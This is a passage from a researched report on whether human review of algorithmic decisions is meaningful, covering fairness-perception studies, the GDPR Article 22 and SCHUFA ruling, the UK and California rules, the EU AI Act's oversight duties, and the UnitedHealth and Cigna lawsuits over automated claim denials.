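Participants were also more confident in the adjustable predictions, at 48 out of 100 compared with 41, but these predictions were slightly worse. They missed the pupil's true rank by an average of 18.0 percentile points, compared with 17.4 for the estimates that could not be changed. Participants changed 63% of the estimates they could adjust, so they were not simply approving them. But they changed only 60% of the estimates with the largest errors, compared with 64% of the others, and made smaller changes to them when they did. The 0.6-point difference in accuracy is small, however, and experts might have done better.

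This is good evidence that having control themselves makes people more willing to use an algorithm. It applies to a caseworker who can override a system, but not necessarily to an applicant who only hears that a caseworker can.

Yurrita Semperena, Draws and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, studied perceived fairness from the applicant's side. They asked 267 people about loan decisions and varied whether the process offered explanations, human oversight and a way to contest the result. Explanations and the chance to contest made the process seem fairer, while human oversight had no detectable effect. A study of this size could miss a small benefit, but the result is evidence against the idea that a "human in the loop" label reliably makes a system look fair.

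It is also surprising given what people say they want. Sele and Chugunova asked participants how often a human should monitor algorithms that make important decisions, on a scale from 0 (never) to 100 (always), and the average answer was 75.3. Perhaps people take a human's presence for granted and only notice when it is missing, or they may doubt that an unspecified human will do much for them.

*Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Yurrita, Verma and colleagues, 2025) gives some support to the second possibility. The researchers varied who the decision-maker was, among other things, and found that this affected perceived fairness by changing how able and honest the decision-maker seemed. If that possibility is right, the bank's long statement, with its eleven analysts and yearly tests, should reassure customers more than "a trained professional reviews every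 alert".

Measuring the effect of such a label also requires separating it from the effect of the result. *Factors Influencing Perceived Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2020) describes an experiment that did this by telling people at random that they had passed or failed. Some read that the algorithm made the final decision, and others that its decision was then considered case by case. People found the algorithm fairer when it had decided in their favour, even if they knew it was biased against some groups. A bank that surveyed only customers whose accounts it had never frozen would therefore learn little about how its human reviewers affect trust.

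### Why these reactions don't reveal a speaker's motive

Most of these experiments asked participants to judge vignettes, short stories written by the researchers. They can show how an audience reacts to a human's involvement, but not why a real spokesperson mentioned it. After the first fatal crash of a Tesla on Autopilot, in 2016, the company wrote that "neither Autopilot nor the driver noticed" the white side of a truck against a bright sky. Awad and colleagues note that press attention then turned to the driver, including a rumour about a Harry Potter film that proved to be unsupported. This fits their results, but Tesla might have written the sentence to shift blame, to explain the crash accurately, or because its lawyers approved it.

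A firm might also name an employee to protect itself and lose goodwill by doing so, as Srinivasan and Abi's results suggest it could. To establish the firm's motive, an investigator would therefore need evidence beyond the statement's effect, such as earlier drafts, emails between the press office and the lawyers, or proof that the firm already knew its reviewers had no time to review.

Vignettes also give participants facts that the public rarely has, such as whether the reviewer could have prevented the harm. None of the experiments on outside audiences described here varied the reviewer's authority. *Don't blame me* (2026) did, by giving 274 people who supervised a simulated drone six, four, two or one possible action in each emergency. But it measured how responsible the supervisors felt, not what others thought of them.

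Researchers could test this directly and fairly cheaply with four versions of the bank's statement about the frozen accounts: one that mentions no human, one with the usual short sentence, one with all six particulars, and one that admits to the contractor's 72 seconds. Nyilasy and colleagues calculated that they needed about 130 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting a small to moderate effect, so four groups would take about 520. Participants would rate the reviewer, the bank and the software separately. Comparing the first two groups would show whether the short sentence protects the bank, and comparing the second with the fourth would show whether admitting to the 72 seconds moves the blame back to the bank.

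## What laws and regulations require of the human reviewer

The bank's sentence, "A trained professional reviews every alert," could have legal consequences even if it had no effect on public opinion. Some laws give people extra rights only when a machine decides alone, so a company whose staff really make the decisions has fewer obligations to its customers. Other laws require a human overseer, and a company subject to one of them is also claiming to comply when it publishes such a sentence.

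### How "a human decides" takes a system outside the rule

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it affects them legally or in a similarly significant way. An organisation may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. In the contract and consent cases, the person can demand that a human intervene, give their view and contest the result. They can also ask for meaningful information about the logic behind the decision.

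All of this depends on the word "solely". If the invented bank were in the EU, it could try to take its fraud software outside Article 22 like this:

1. Freezing an account can affect the customer significantly, so a bank that let the software decide alone would need one of the three justifications.
2. The bank has a contractor confirm each freeze.
3. It says that the contractor decides and the software only recommends.
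4. If so, the decision isn't based solely on automated processing, and Article 22 doesn't apply.
5. A customer can then no longer use Article 22 to demand human intervention, because a human has already intervened.

If the contractor had only 72 seconds and a risk score to review the decision, the customer has lost the GDPR right to a proper human review because an inadequate one took place. The bank would still have to obey the rest of the GDPR, including its rules on fairness and accuracy.

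European data protection regulators hold that an organisation can't avoid Article 22 of the GDPR by fabricating human involvement, and that a person who routinely applies the machine's results without influencing them doesn't count as human involvement. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. The regulators also expect organisations to record how far a human is involved and at what stage. A contractor who can comment on a freeze but not lift it would fail this test, and so would one who sees only a score. The regulators set no minimum time for a review.

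The European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 in November 2025, as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. Its version would let a company automate a decision needed for a contract even if a human could have made it. The member states, which the Council represents, seem to have resisted. *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by the digital rights network EDRi, found that an early compromise text from the Council had dropped the changes to the article's structure. The Council agreed its negotiating position in October 2026, but talks must wait until the European Parliament has agreed its own (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*). Article 22 therefore keeps its original wording for now.

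### When the score is itself the decision

A company can also try to avoid Article 22 by saying that a human at another company makes the decision. A lender turned down a woman, called OQ in the court papers, after the German credit agency SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. When she asked SCHUFA what information it held on her, it told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It also said that it only supplied information and that its partners made the decisions.

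In *SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if lenders draw "strongly" on the result. The judges read "decision" broadly enough to include the calculation. SCHUFA's calculation was automated, and it affected applicants significantly because of how lenders used it. The German court that referred the case had found that banks refused a loan in almost all cases when the score was low. Article 22 of the GDPR therefore forbids calculating such a score unless one of the exceptions applies, and the judges said this ban holds even if nobody invokes it.

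The EU Court of Justice was worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank counted as making the decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the logic behind its score to OQ, the loan applicant. The bank might have to explain it but couldn't, because it doesn't know how SCHUFA weighs the factors.

After this ruling, a company that produces scores can't rely on the mere presence of a loan officer at another firm. But the judges set no threshold for "strongly". They also didn't decide whether SCHUFA had broken the law, and left the German court to check whether a national statute authorised the scoring. The ruling is a less certain guide for a bank that calculates its own scores and employs its own reviewers, where the regulators' test of authority and competence is likely to matter more.

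The Court relied on how often banks followed a low score, but a high rate of agreement could result from either careless reviewers or an accurate system. That ambiguity matters less here because even a loan officer who studies every file carefully can't tell an applicant how SCHUFA arrived at the score, so the applicant needs SCHUFA's explanation either way.

### Britain's "meaningful human involvement"

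Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, fully in force since 5 February 2026, replaces Article 22 with four new articles. A decision is now solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone applying this test must consider how far the decision relies on profiling, but Parliament did not otherwise define "meaningful". A minister can do so case by case, in regulations that Parliament must approve, and could therefore declare that a particular kind of quick check is or is not meaningful.

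The Act also gives organisations less to gain from having a human decide. Most solely automated decisions are now lawful, provided the organisation tells people about them and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. Tighter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity, or rely on a new legal basis called recognised legitimate interest. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO Consults on Draft Automated Decision-Making Guidance* quotes the regulator, the ICO, describing a shift "from a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards". While the bill was before Parliament, the Public Law Project, a legal charity, objected in its *Written evidence for the Data (Use and Access) Bill Public Bill Committee* that the clause removes people's existing right for every decision that doesn't use sensitive data.

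A British company that wants to automate can now do so openly, so it has less reason to pay someone to click "confirm". That side effect may be welcome, but customers may have to wait with a frozen account until a human looks at their case.

The ICO has proposed a fairly demanding reading of "meaningful". Under the draft guidance in ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), the reviewer should:

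- assess the decision at a point when this can affect the outcome;
- be able to influence the outcome;
- have the discretion and authority to alter it;
- have the training and qualifications to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks;
- take into account the relevant data and factors behind the decision.

The ICO's examples include a frozen bank account, so the draft is easy to apply to the invented bank. A reviewer who reads alerts the morning after the freeze is too late, because the review has to happen before the bank applies the decision. A reviewer who can only add a comment lacks authority, and one who sees only a risk score can't weigh the relevant data. A contractor with one afternoon of training probably doesn't understand the system well enough. The bank also can't rely on the engineers who designed the software, because they finished their work long before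 this customer's case arose. But if the contractor is qualified, sees the whole file and can release the account, the draft doesn't rule out a 72-second review.

The criteria apply to every decision, so spot checks aren't enough. A bank that reviewed a random tenth of its alerts would still be making solely automated decisions about the rest. The ICO also tells organisations to record how the human was involved, but doesn't specify that the record should show how long the review took.

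All this is provisional, because the ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) is a consultation draft that will inform a statutory code of practice. It was still a draft in August, according to Arnold & Porter's *The ICO's New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice* (2026). The firm expects courts to have to take the finished code into account, which would give it more weight than ordinary guidance.

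### What the ICO found when it looked at employers

The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, part of a report on recruitment, describes employers who used software to score job applicants. Most believed the software only supported decisions, because hiring managers looked at the scores and picked the candidates. The ICO concluded from the evidence it saw that the software was making the decisions without any meaningful human check.

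In the ICO's case study, the software marks candidates red, amber or green. The manager was trained to review all the scores, but gives the green candidates a real review and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO counts the red candidates' rejections as solely automated, even though a human clicked the button.

The rule can therefore cover some of an employer's decisions and not others, even when the same manager uses the same software on the same afternoon. "A hiring manager makes every decision" would be true but would still misdescribe the red group's legal position. The candidates who lose out also get the least human attention, and they have no easy way to discover this, since a rejection looks the same to them whether it followed a glance or half an hour of review.

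The employers were not necessarily lying. They had told managers to review the scores, and many seem to have assumed that the managers were doing so, as Politiken's editors did in their correction. The ICO now expects employers either to make sure that a person properly considers each candidate or to accept that they are automating and provide the safeguards. In a survey of 1,000 British recruitment and human resources professionals that the ICO cites, 37% said they automated rejections entirely.

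### Weaker tests for spies and different ones for police

The same British Act contains a much easier test for the intelligence services. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if the process lacks "an opportunity for a human being to accept, reject or influence the decision". The opportunity is enough, even if nobody takes it. The bank's contractor would pass this test, and so would an officer who could have opened the file but didn't.

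The police have to meet the "meaningful" test, but they can withhold the usual safeguards for reasons such as protecting an investigation or public security. If they do, they must reconsider the decision with meaningful human involvement as soon as reasonably practicable, even though the person affected can't ask for a review.

### California's three conditions

California's privacy regulator has issued binding regulations, in effect since January 2026, that spell out the human reviewer's role. Businesses already using automated technology for significant decisions about people's jobs, loans, housing, education or health care have until 1 January 2027 to comply. From that date, they must notify people in advance, explain the technology on request and, in many cases, let people opt out.

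The regulations cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, which means that the business uses the output without "human involvement". A human counts as involved only if they know how to interpret and use the output, analyse it along with any other information relevant to the decision, and have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis.

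These conditions are close to the ICO's, but California's regulator originally wanted to go further. An earlier draft also covered technology that "substantially facilitates" a human decision, for instance because its output is a key factor, and this would have included a credit score like SCHUFA's. The final version does not cover a lender whose qualified staff analyse the score and the rest of the file, even if they follow the score nearly every time. The European judges looked at how much the score determined the result, while a Californian investigator has to look at what the loan officer did. The loan officer's conduct is harder to establish from outside because it requires evidence about individual reviews.

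A business can also refuse to let people opt out of decisions made without a human if it lets them appeal to a qualified reviewer who can overturn the result. This helps only those who appeal, and Cigna expected 5% of patients to do so.

### The overseer that the EU's AI Act demands

The EU's AI Act requires those who use a high-risk system to have a human oversee it. High-risk systems include many used in hiring, education, credit, policing and migration. The invented bank's software probably would not qualify, because the Act's entry on creditworthiness excludes systems for detecting financial fraud.

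Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires the provider, the organisation that develops the system, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As appropriate, the overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, spot anomalies, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system safely. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name.

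Article 26(2) requires the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to assign oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". "Support" is the closest the Act comes to addressing the reviewer's working conditions. A regulator could reasonably argue that it includes enough time, since an overseer with 400 cases a day is poorly supported whatever their qualifications, but the text doesn't require that reading.

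A provider can sometimes rely on a human's role to avoid this regime too. A system on the high-risk list can be exempt if it poses no significant risk and doesn't materially influence the outcome of decisions, for example because it only prepares material for a human assessment. The provider has to document its reasons, and a listed system that profiles people is always high-risk. Software that scores job applicants on their personal traits therefore can't qualify for the exemption, even if hiring managers look at the scores.

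None of these duties applies yet. The Council adopted an amendment to the Act on 29 June 2026, as Digital Policy Alert's *Council of the European Union adopted Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation* records. The amendment postponed the duties for listed uses, such as hiring, to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, to 2 August 2028. A company that advertises "AI Act-compliant human oversight" in December 2026 is describing a standard that no regulator can yet enforce against it.

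### Two people checking one match

The Act's most specific rule is for remote biometric identification, such as searching a database for a face caught on camera. Nobody may act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The system's logs must identify these people, so an investigator would know whom to question. Outsiders rarely knew this in the Deloitte and South African policy cases.

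The second person probably doesn't add much. As in Kimberlee Williams's case, both people would start from a face that the software had picked for its resemblance to the suspect, so they would both depend on the search even if they judged the match independently of each other. The two-person check should work better against haste or a careless click than against a convincing lookalike.

National lawmakers can also waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate. Another provision forbids police from making a decision that has an adverse legal effect on someone based "solely" on the output of a search of recorded footage. It is unclear whether a decision still counts as based "solely" on that output if an officer has also looked at the photograph. Detroit's rule avoids this question by forbidding arrests based only on the software's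 lead and a person's identification of the suspect.

### Weapons, federal agencies and health insurers

American rules on human reviewers range from very general to very specific. The Pentagon's 2023 version of Directive 3000.09 requires designers of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't define "appropriate". Operators must also have adequate training, an interface they can readily understand, and clear procedures for switching functions on and off.

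Here too, a human decision can remove a safeguard. A weapon that attacks only targets an operator has selected counts as semi-autonomous, and it generally doesn't need the senior officials' approval that the directive requires for autonomous weapons. This exemption makes sense if the operator really selects the targets, but the directive covers only weapons, not software like Maven that helps people find targets. An officer could glance at a list drawn up by software and approve a target, and that target would still count as selected by a human when a missile was fired at it.

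The main guidance for civilian agencies is M-25-21, a memorandum that the White House's Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025. It applies to "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a significant effect on people's rights or safety. Agencies have to train and assess the people who operate such systems, and ensure human oversight, intervention and accountability suited to the use. A system can be high-impact whether or not a human oversees the decision so, unlike under Article 22, an agency can't avoid the requirements by adding a nominal reviewer. The memorandum is much vaguer about what a suitable reviewer would need.

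Spatola sees the same weakness in a newer White House policy framework and in emerging state laws. He argues that policymakers tend to ask whether a human can technically intervene, rather than whether the job leaves that person able to scrutinise anything. If it does not, he writes, oversight can become "procedural theater".

California's law on health insurance is far more exact. Since January 2025, a tool that uses AI may not deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the specific clinical issue, may decide whether care is medically necessary. They must consider the treating doctor's recommendation, the patient's medical history where applicable, and the individual circumstances. When an insurer tells a doctor of a denial, it must also give the name and telephone number of the professional responsible.

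Cigna's doctors, who according to former employees did not see patients' records, could hardly have met this standard in 1.2 seconds. The law sets no minimum review time, but it indirectly rules out the fastest reviews by requiring reviewers to consider a patient's history, which takes longer to read than a click. The only time limits are maximums. When California's legislators added the AI rules, the statute already gave insurers at most five business days for an ordinary request and 72 hours for an urgent one. Those limits protect patients from delay but also pressure reviewers to hurry. The law also leaves a gap, because state insurance rules generally don't apply to employers who pay their workers' medical claims themselves.

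### How the rules score on the six particulars

In the table, "Yes" means the rule sets a requirement an inspector could check, and "Partly" means it covers the point vaguely or by implication. In the last column, "Yes" means the rule requires a named individual to answer for the decision, and "Partly" means responsibility lies with the organisation or is stated only in general terms.

| Rule | Who reviewed | Competence | Time | Information | Authority | Who answers |
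|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22, with regulators' guidance | Partly | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, text alone | No | No | No | No | No | Partly |
| ICO draft guidance, March 2026 | Partly | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| California privacy regulations | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| EU AI Act, general oversight duties | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly |
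| EU AI Act, two-person biometric check | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes | Partly |
| Pentagon Directive 3000.09 | Yes | Yes | No | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| US federal memorandum M-25-21 | No | Yes | No | No | Partly | Partly |
| California health insurance law | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Eight of the nine rules require competence, and six clearly require authority. None sets a minimum time per case, and the AI Act's "necessary support" is the only wording that suggests one. The nine rules are the best-known examples from three jurisdictions, not a random sample, and some scores are debatable. For example, the AI Act gets half credit for information because it requires that overseers be able to understand the system, but not that anyone show them the full file of the person concerned.

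Unlike these rules, organisations' public statements after failures focused more on who was accountable for the error than on how competent the reviewer was. An organisation subject to one of these rules should already have the missing facts about the reviewer's training and authority on file, and could publish them. It may well have no figure for review time, because nobody requires one.

### Whether lawmakers could set a minimum time

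There are decent reasons for laws not to set a minimum review time. A fraud alert may need five minutes and an asylum claim a day, so a single figure would be wrong for most uses. A reviewer can also meet a minimum by leaving the file open without reading it. In the pathology experiment, experts without a countdown made as many harmful switches as experts with one, so extra time doesn't guarantee better checking.

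Lawmakers have limited reviewers' speed before. In the 1980s, American newspapers reported that overworked laboratory staff were missing cancers in cervical smears. Congress passed a law in 1988, and under the federal rules that followed, a person may examine no more than 100 slides in 24 hours, spread over at least eight hours of work, which averages 4.8 minutes per slide. The limit is an absolute maximum, and laboratories must not use it as a target. A second person also has to re-examine at least 10% of the cases that the first found negative.

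This rule limits workload, which is easier to enforce than a minimum time for each case. An inspector can count slides and hours without watching anyone work, and the examiner can still spend one minute on an easy slide and 15 on a hard one. Under the same rule, the bank's contractor could review at most 100 alerts per shift, instead of 400. The second look at negative results also tests whether reviewers catch what they should, though the second reader knows that the first found nothing.

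A workload cap suits smears because the slides are fairly similar and the task is well understood. A regulator would have to set separate figures for benefit claims, job applications and so on, and revise them as the software changed. It might be simpler to make each organisation set its own cap, justify it and publish it. That wouldn't ensure good reviews, but readers could see from a cap of 3,000 an hour, for example, that a reviewer could be spending an average of only 1.2 seconds on each case.

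### Green's objection to oversight policies

More detailed requirements for human reviewers help only if a well-equipped person can do the job. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green surveyed 41 policies and argued that they rest on the unexamined assumption that people can oversee algorithms effectively. Some of the policies restrict solely automated decisions, some stress that officials keep their discretion, and others require the human's input to be meaningful. Green found that the evidence was against all three approaches, because people generally can't judge well when to follow an algorithm and when to override it, and training or explanations don't reliably fix this.

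Green's second objection follows from the first. If oversight doesn't work, a policy that requires it makes a flawed system look acceptable. An agency can adopt a controversial algorithm because a human will supposedly catch its errors, and when something goes wrong, the agency and the vendor can blame the human. Green thinks such policies can be worse than none, because without the promise of a human check, officials would have to defend the algorithm itself.

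The first objection is well supported for errors that a system doesn't flag. It is too sweeping for false alarms, which reviewers such as the staff in Baltimore County can be good at rejecting. The second objection is harder to test because it concerns how officials and legislators would have behaved without the policy. In the one loan experiment that measured the effect of mentioning human oversight, mentioning it didn't make decisions seem fairer to the public. Officials, who buy the systems, could still find it reassuring.

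Green proposes shifting the burden of proof to agencies. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and show evidence that the planned oversight works. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval. Before anyone relied on their reviewers, the two invented offices with identical override rates would have to measure how many errors those reviewers catch. None of the nine rules in the table requires an organisation to publish that figure.

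### What the AI Act can enforce

European legislators did consider automation bias, which answers part of Green's complaint. Johann Laux and Hannah Ruschemeier point out in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) that the Act requires providers to enable awareness of the bias but doesn't directly regulate the risk of it. The duty falls on providers, but much of the bias comes from the setting in which people use a system, such as their workload and incentives, which the deployer controls. Providers do control the design, but the Act doesn't clearly require a design that reduces the bias.

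An awareness duty is also easy to fulfil without changing anything. A regulator can check whether the manual contains a warning and whether staff attended a course, but will find it much harder to prove that a particular reviewer was unaware of the bias, or that the bias caused a particular mistake, because people make the same mistakes without software. The experiments give little reason to think a warning is enough, since flawed advice misled even the trained physicians in Pakistan.

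Laux and Ruschemeier suggest using harmonised standards, the technical documents that companies can follow to show they comply with EU law. These could refer to current research on how people work with AI, and committees can update them more easily than legislators can amend an Act. A standard could, for example, require a provider to test whether typical users notice planted errors. The postponement to December 2027 leaves time to write such a standard, but reviewers will work without these protections for longer.

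### Oversight by more than one person

Gaube and colleagues accept much of Green's diagnosis. They write that people can miss errors, can add errors of their own, and may sometimes face a task no human could do. They argue that badly designed oversight creates an illusion of control by making someone responsible without giving them the means to prevent harm. They recommend that organizations stop expecting one reviewer to do everything.

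They divide oversight into at least three layers. In a hospital, a radiologist corrects the AI's report on one patient in real time. Developers watch for a gradual decline in accuracy over many patients, and retrain the system if they find one. A compliance officer can demand changes if the hospital isn't meeting its legal duties. Some problems are visible only across many cases. For example, an analyst with 5,000 hiring decisions can tell whether the software rejects women too often, which a hiring manager looking at one rejected woman can't.

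This comes close to the institutional oversight that Green wants, but it doesn't require public approval. Gaube and colleagues also judge oversight by its results, meaning whether it makes harm less likely and less severe. The least demanding form is a handover, where a person takes over when the system fails. Detecting errors is harder, and what they call synergy, where the human and the AI together do better than either alone, is the hardest. A legislator could use these distinctions to say what a reviewer is for, which most of the rules in the table don't specify.

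The framework also treats the time available for reviews as the organisation's responsibility. Its example about brain scans lists, under oversight, the time allocated to reviewing the AI's outputs. None of the nine rules clearly requires a hospital to record this. The framework is a proposal by researchers, so hospitals have no legal duty to follow it.

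## How courts have treated claims of human review

Claims of human review reach courts in two ways. A customer may sue because a machine made a decision that the company had promised to leave to people. Or an injured person may sue the organisation behind an AI system, and the organisation may respond that a human was responsible. American judges have let patients sue two health insurers over promises that medical staff would make decisions, though no court has found that either insurer broke its promise. Arguing that a human was responsible has sometimes protected an organisation, but usually only in part.

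### UnitedHealth's promise that medical staff decide

UnitedHealth sells Medicare Advantage plans, which are private alternatives to the American government's health insurance for older people. Its coverage documents said that "Clinical Services Staff and Physicians make decisions on the health care services" members receive. In November 2023, relatives of two dead members, one of them Gene Lokken, sued the company. The relatives, and other members who joined them, allege that UnitedHealth let a program called nH Predict decide how long to pay for patients' nursing and rehabilitation after a hospital stay. The program estimates how much care a patient will need by comparing the patient with similar earlier ones. The plaintiffs also allege that staff who departed from its estimates risked dismissal.

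In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed five of the seven claims against UnitedHealth and allowed two to proceed, for breach of contract and for breach of the duty of good faith that the law reads into contracts. The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025) explains that federal Medicare law overrides state law on the same subject. The court could not have decided whether UnitedHealth handled claims in bad faith without judging whether using nH Predict was reasonable, and federal rules already govern how insurers make coverage decisions. The breach of contract claim only requires the court to compare what the company did with what it wrote.

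The lawsuit survives largely because of one sentence about human review. If the documents had said only that "we" decide on your care, the plaintiffs would have had much less to enforce, regardless of how the company made its decisions. This gives other insurers a reason to either check that such sentences are true or delete them.

Medicare members must normally go through four levels of appeal before they can sue, and none of the plaintiffs had. Tunheim waived the requirement because, if the allegations are true, UnitedHealth issued a new denial whenever a patient won an appeal and paid the few claims that got close to the end, so that hardly anyone could finish the process.

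UnitedHealth denies that nH Predict made the decisions. UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) describes how its subsidiary naviHealth reviews stays in nursing facilities. About 2,000 care coordinators, such as nurses and physical therapists, can approve care but not deny it. When a coordinator can't tell whether care is medically necessary, the case goes to one of about 122 medical directors. The directors are licensed physicians with eight to twelve weeks of training at naviHealth, and they decide from the patient's clinical information "without relying on nH Predict".

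This claim is far more specific than the one in the coverage documents. It describes who reviews cases and their competence, information and authority, and the numbers allow a rough check on time. If all 122 directors spent eight hours a day on reviews and 20 minutes on each, they could handle 2,928 cases a day. UnitedHealth has agreed to give the plaintiffs data on how many notices ending coverage it issued, so their experts could calculate an upper limit on the average time directors spent per denial. The true average would be lower, because the directors also review cases they approve and work for other insurers.

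The company's account of nH Predict has changed, or at least become more precise. Tunheim's opinion says UnitedHealth denied "any use" of the program. The 2026 memorandum acknowledges that coordinators use it to plan a patient's discharge and to help choose when to review whether a stay should continue. The two accounts are consistent if the earlier denial was only about coverage decisions. But a program that influences when a review takes place may also influence when coverage ends, even if a physician makes every denial personally. The court has not yet considered whether that would break a promise that staff and physicians "make decisions".

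### What the insurer has to hand over

UnitedHealth asked the US District Court for the District of Minnesota to limit the first stage of evidence-gathering to whether nH Predict had replaced physicians in the named plaintiffs' own cases. The court refused, and in March 2026 Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins ordered the company to produce documents on how nH Predict works, what UnitedHealth hoped to gain from it and whether it was "designed to supplant physician decision-making" (*Order on Motion to Compel Discovery*, 2026). The company must also disclose how it evaluated, paid and disciplined the coordinators and medical directors who make recommendations, and who sits on its internal AI Review Board.

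These records bear on matters that public statements about human review nearly always omit. For example, a medical director with full authority to approve care may use it less if approvals count against them in an annual evaluation. ArentFox Schiff's *Federal Court Orders Broad Discovery Against UHC in AI Coverage Denial Lawsuit* adds that UnitedHealth must identify the staff involved in denying coverage to 300 patients. The company had objected that naming everyone involved in such decisions would mean identifying thousands of current and former employees.

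Some of the records go back to January 2017, two and a half years before UnitedHealth started using the program, so that the plaintiffs can compare its practices before and after. Elkins cited a 2024 Senate report that found UnitedHealth's denial rate for this kind of care more than doubled after the change. But UnitedHealth began using naviHealth and nH Predict at the same time, in July 2019, so the rate alone can't show whether the new denials came from the program, stricter staff or both.

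Elkins also denied the plaintiffs' requests for nH Predict's source code, data, rules and medical guidelines, so they can't run the program themselves and will have to rely on what UnitedHealth's staff wrote about it. The company also does not have to disclose its overall profits, the disciplinary records of all naviHealth employees, or its policies for types of facility where it does not use the program.

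ArentFox Schiff notes that the public won't be able to see the material. So a lawsuit can force an organisation to reveal who its reviewers are and how it treats them, but only to its opponents, at least until a trial or ruling makes some of it public.

The parties have since argued about what a broken promise of human review is worth. *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026) argues that members paid premiums partly for the promised review process and would have paid less had they known that nH Predict would replace it. This theory helps the plaintiffs because they wouldn't have to show that a physician would have approved the care. But someone would have to price a physician's judgement as one feature of an insurance plan, which is hard because hardly any customer has ever bought it separately.

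UnitedHealth answered with the filed-rate doctrine, an American rule under which customers generally can't claim damages on the ground that a price filed with a regulator was too high. The plaintiffs objected that the company was raising this defence more than a year late. Elkins allowed it on 1 September, according to the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Minute Entry* (2026). UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026) now includes the defence, and in it the company also denies any breach. If the defence succeeds, the plaintiffs could still seek compensation for the denied care itself, but that would probably mean examining each patient's case separately.

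So far the court has decided only which claims may proceed and what evidence the company must produce. When Tunheim ruled, he had to assume the allegations were true, and Elkins expressly left for later whether nH Predict made coverage decisions. The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gave the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to ask for permission to sue on behalf of all affected members, and set December 2027 as the earliest trial date. Those dates may have slipped, since in September Elkins gave the plaintiffs' experts an extra month and asked both sides to propose changes to the rest of the schedule.

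### The medical director who pushes the button

A similar case against Cigna has gone further on how little a human can do and still count as the decision-maker. The plaintiffs say their health plans required a medical director to decide whether care was medically necessary. They allege that Cigna's PxDx system denied their claims instead, and that company doctors approved the denials in batches, at an average of 1.2 seconds each.

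Cigna replied that a medical director does make the decisions, because its doctors control PxDx. Judge Dale Drozd rejected this reading of the plan in March 2025. According to InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*, he wrote that it would let an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button", which conflicts with the plan's plain language. He called the interpretation an abuse of discretion, which is a strong finding because American courts often defer to the company that administers a health plan on what the plan's terms mean, and overrule it only if its reading is unreasonable.

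Drozd's reasoning would count against the hypothetical bank if its customers' contracts said that a trained professional decides on every freeze. An ordinary reader of the contract would expect the contractor who clicks "confirm" 400 times a day to have considered each case. The ruling doesn't establish how much consideration is enough, so it leaves open the case of a doctor who opens the file for a minute, which is more than clicking a button but less than most patients imagine.

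The plaintiffs lost on other points, for reasons that matter to anyone trying to enforce a similar promise. Drozd dismissed all their claims for unpaid benefits. Courthouse News reports that they had not identified the plan terms entitling them to the benefits and had relied instead on Cigna's medical coverage policy, which isn't itself a plan. Although Cigna wrote that policy and used it to judge claims, the plaintiffs couldn't sue on it as if it were part of their insurance.

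Three of the six plaintiffs also failed to show that PxDx was involved in their denials, so they could not challenge that kind of review. A Cigna medical officer, Julie Kessel, stated under oath that patients get a separate letter when the company denies a claim through PxDx, and that none of the three had received one. The plaintiffs argued that Cigna routinely conceals its use of the system but offered no evidence of this, according to the US District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025). Patients are poorly placed to prove how their claims were reviewed, because the company keeps those records.

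In its formal answer, Cigna (2025) denied violating the law and denied that PxDx is an "algorithm". The label shouldn't matter much, because the plan's wording requires a decision by a medical director, which would exclude a decision by a spreadsheet as well as one by an algorithm. No trial has yet tested the plaintiffs' account of the process. According to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents by August 2026, and the two sides had proposed that the two remaining plaintiffs seek permission in October to represent a larger class. A second lawsuit over PxDx is under way in Connecticut, and the two cases share witnesses.

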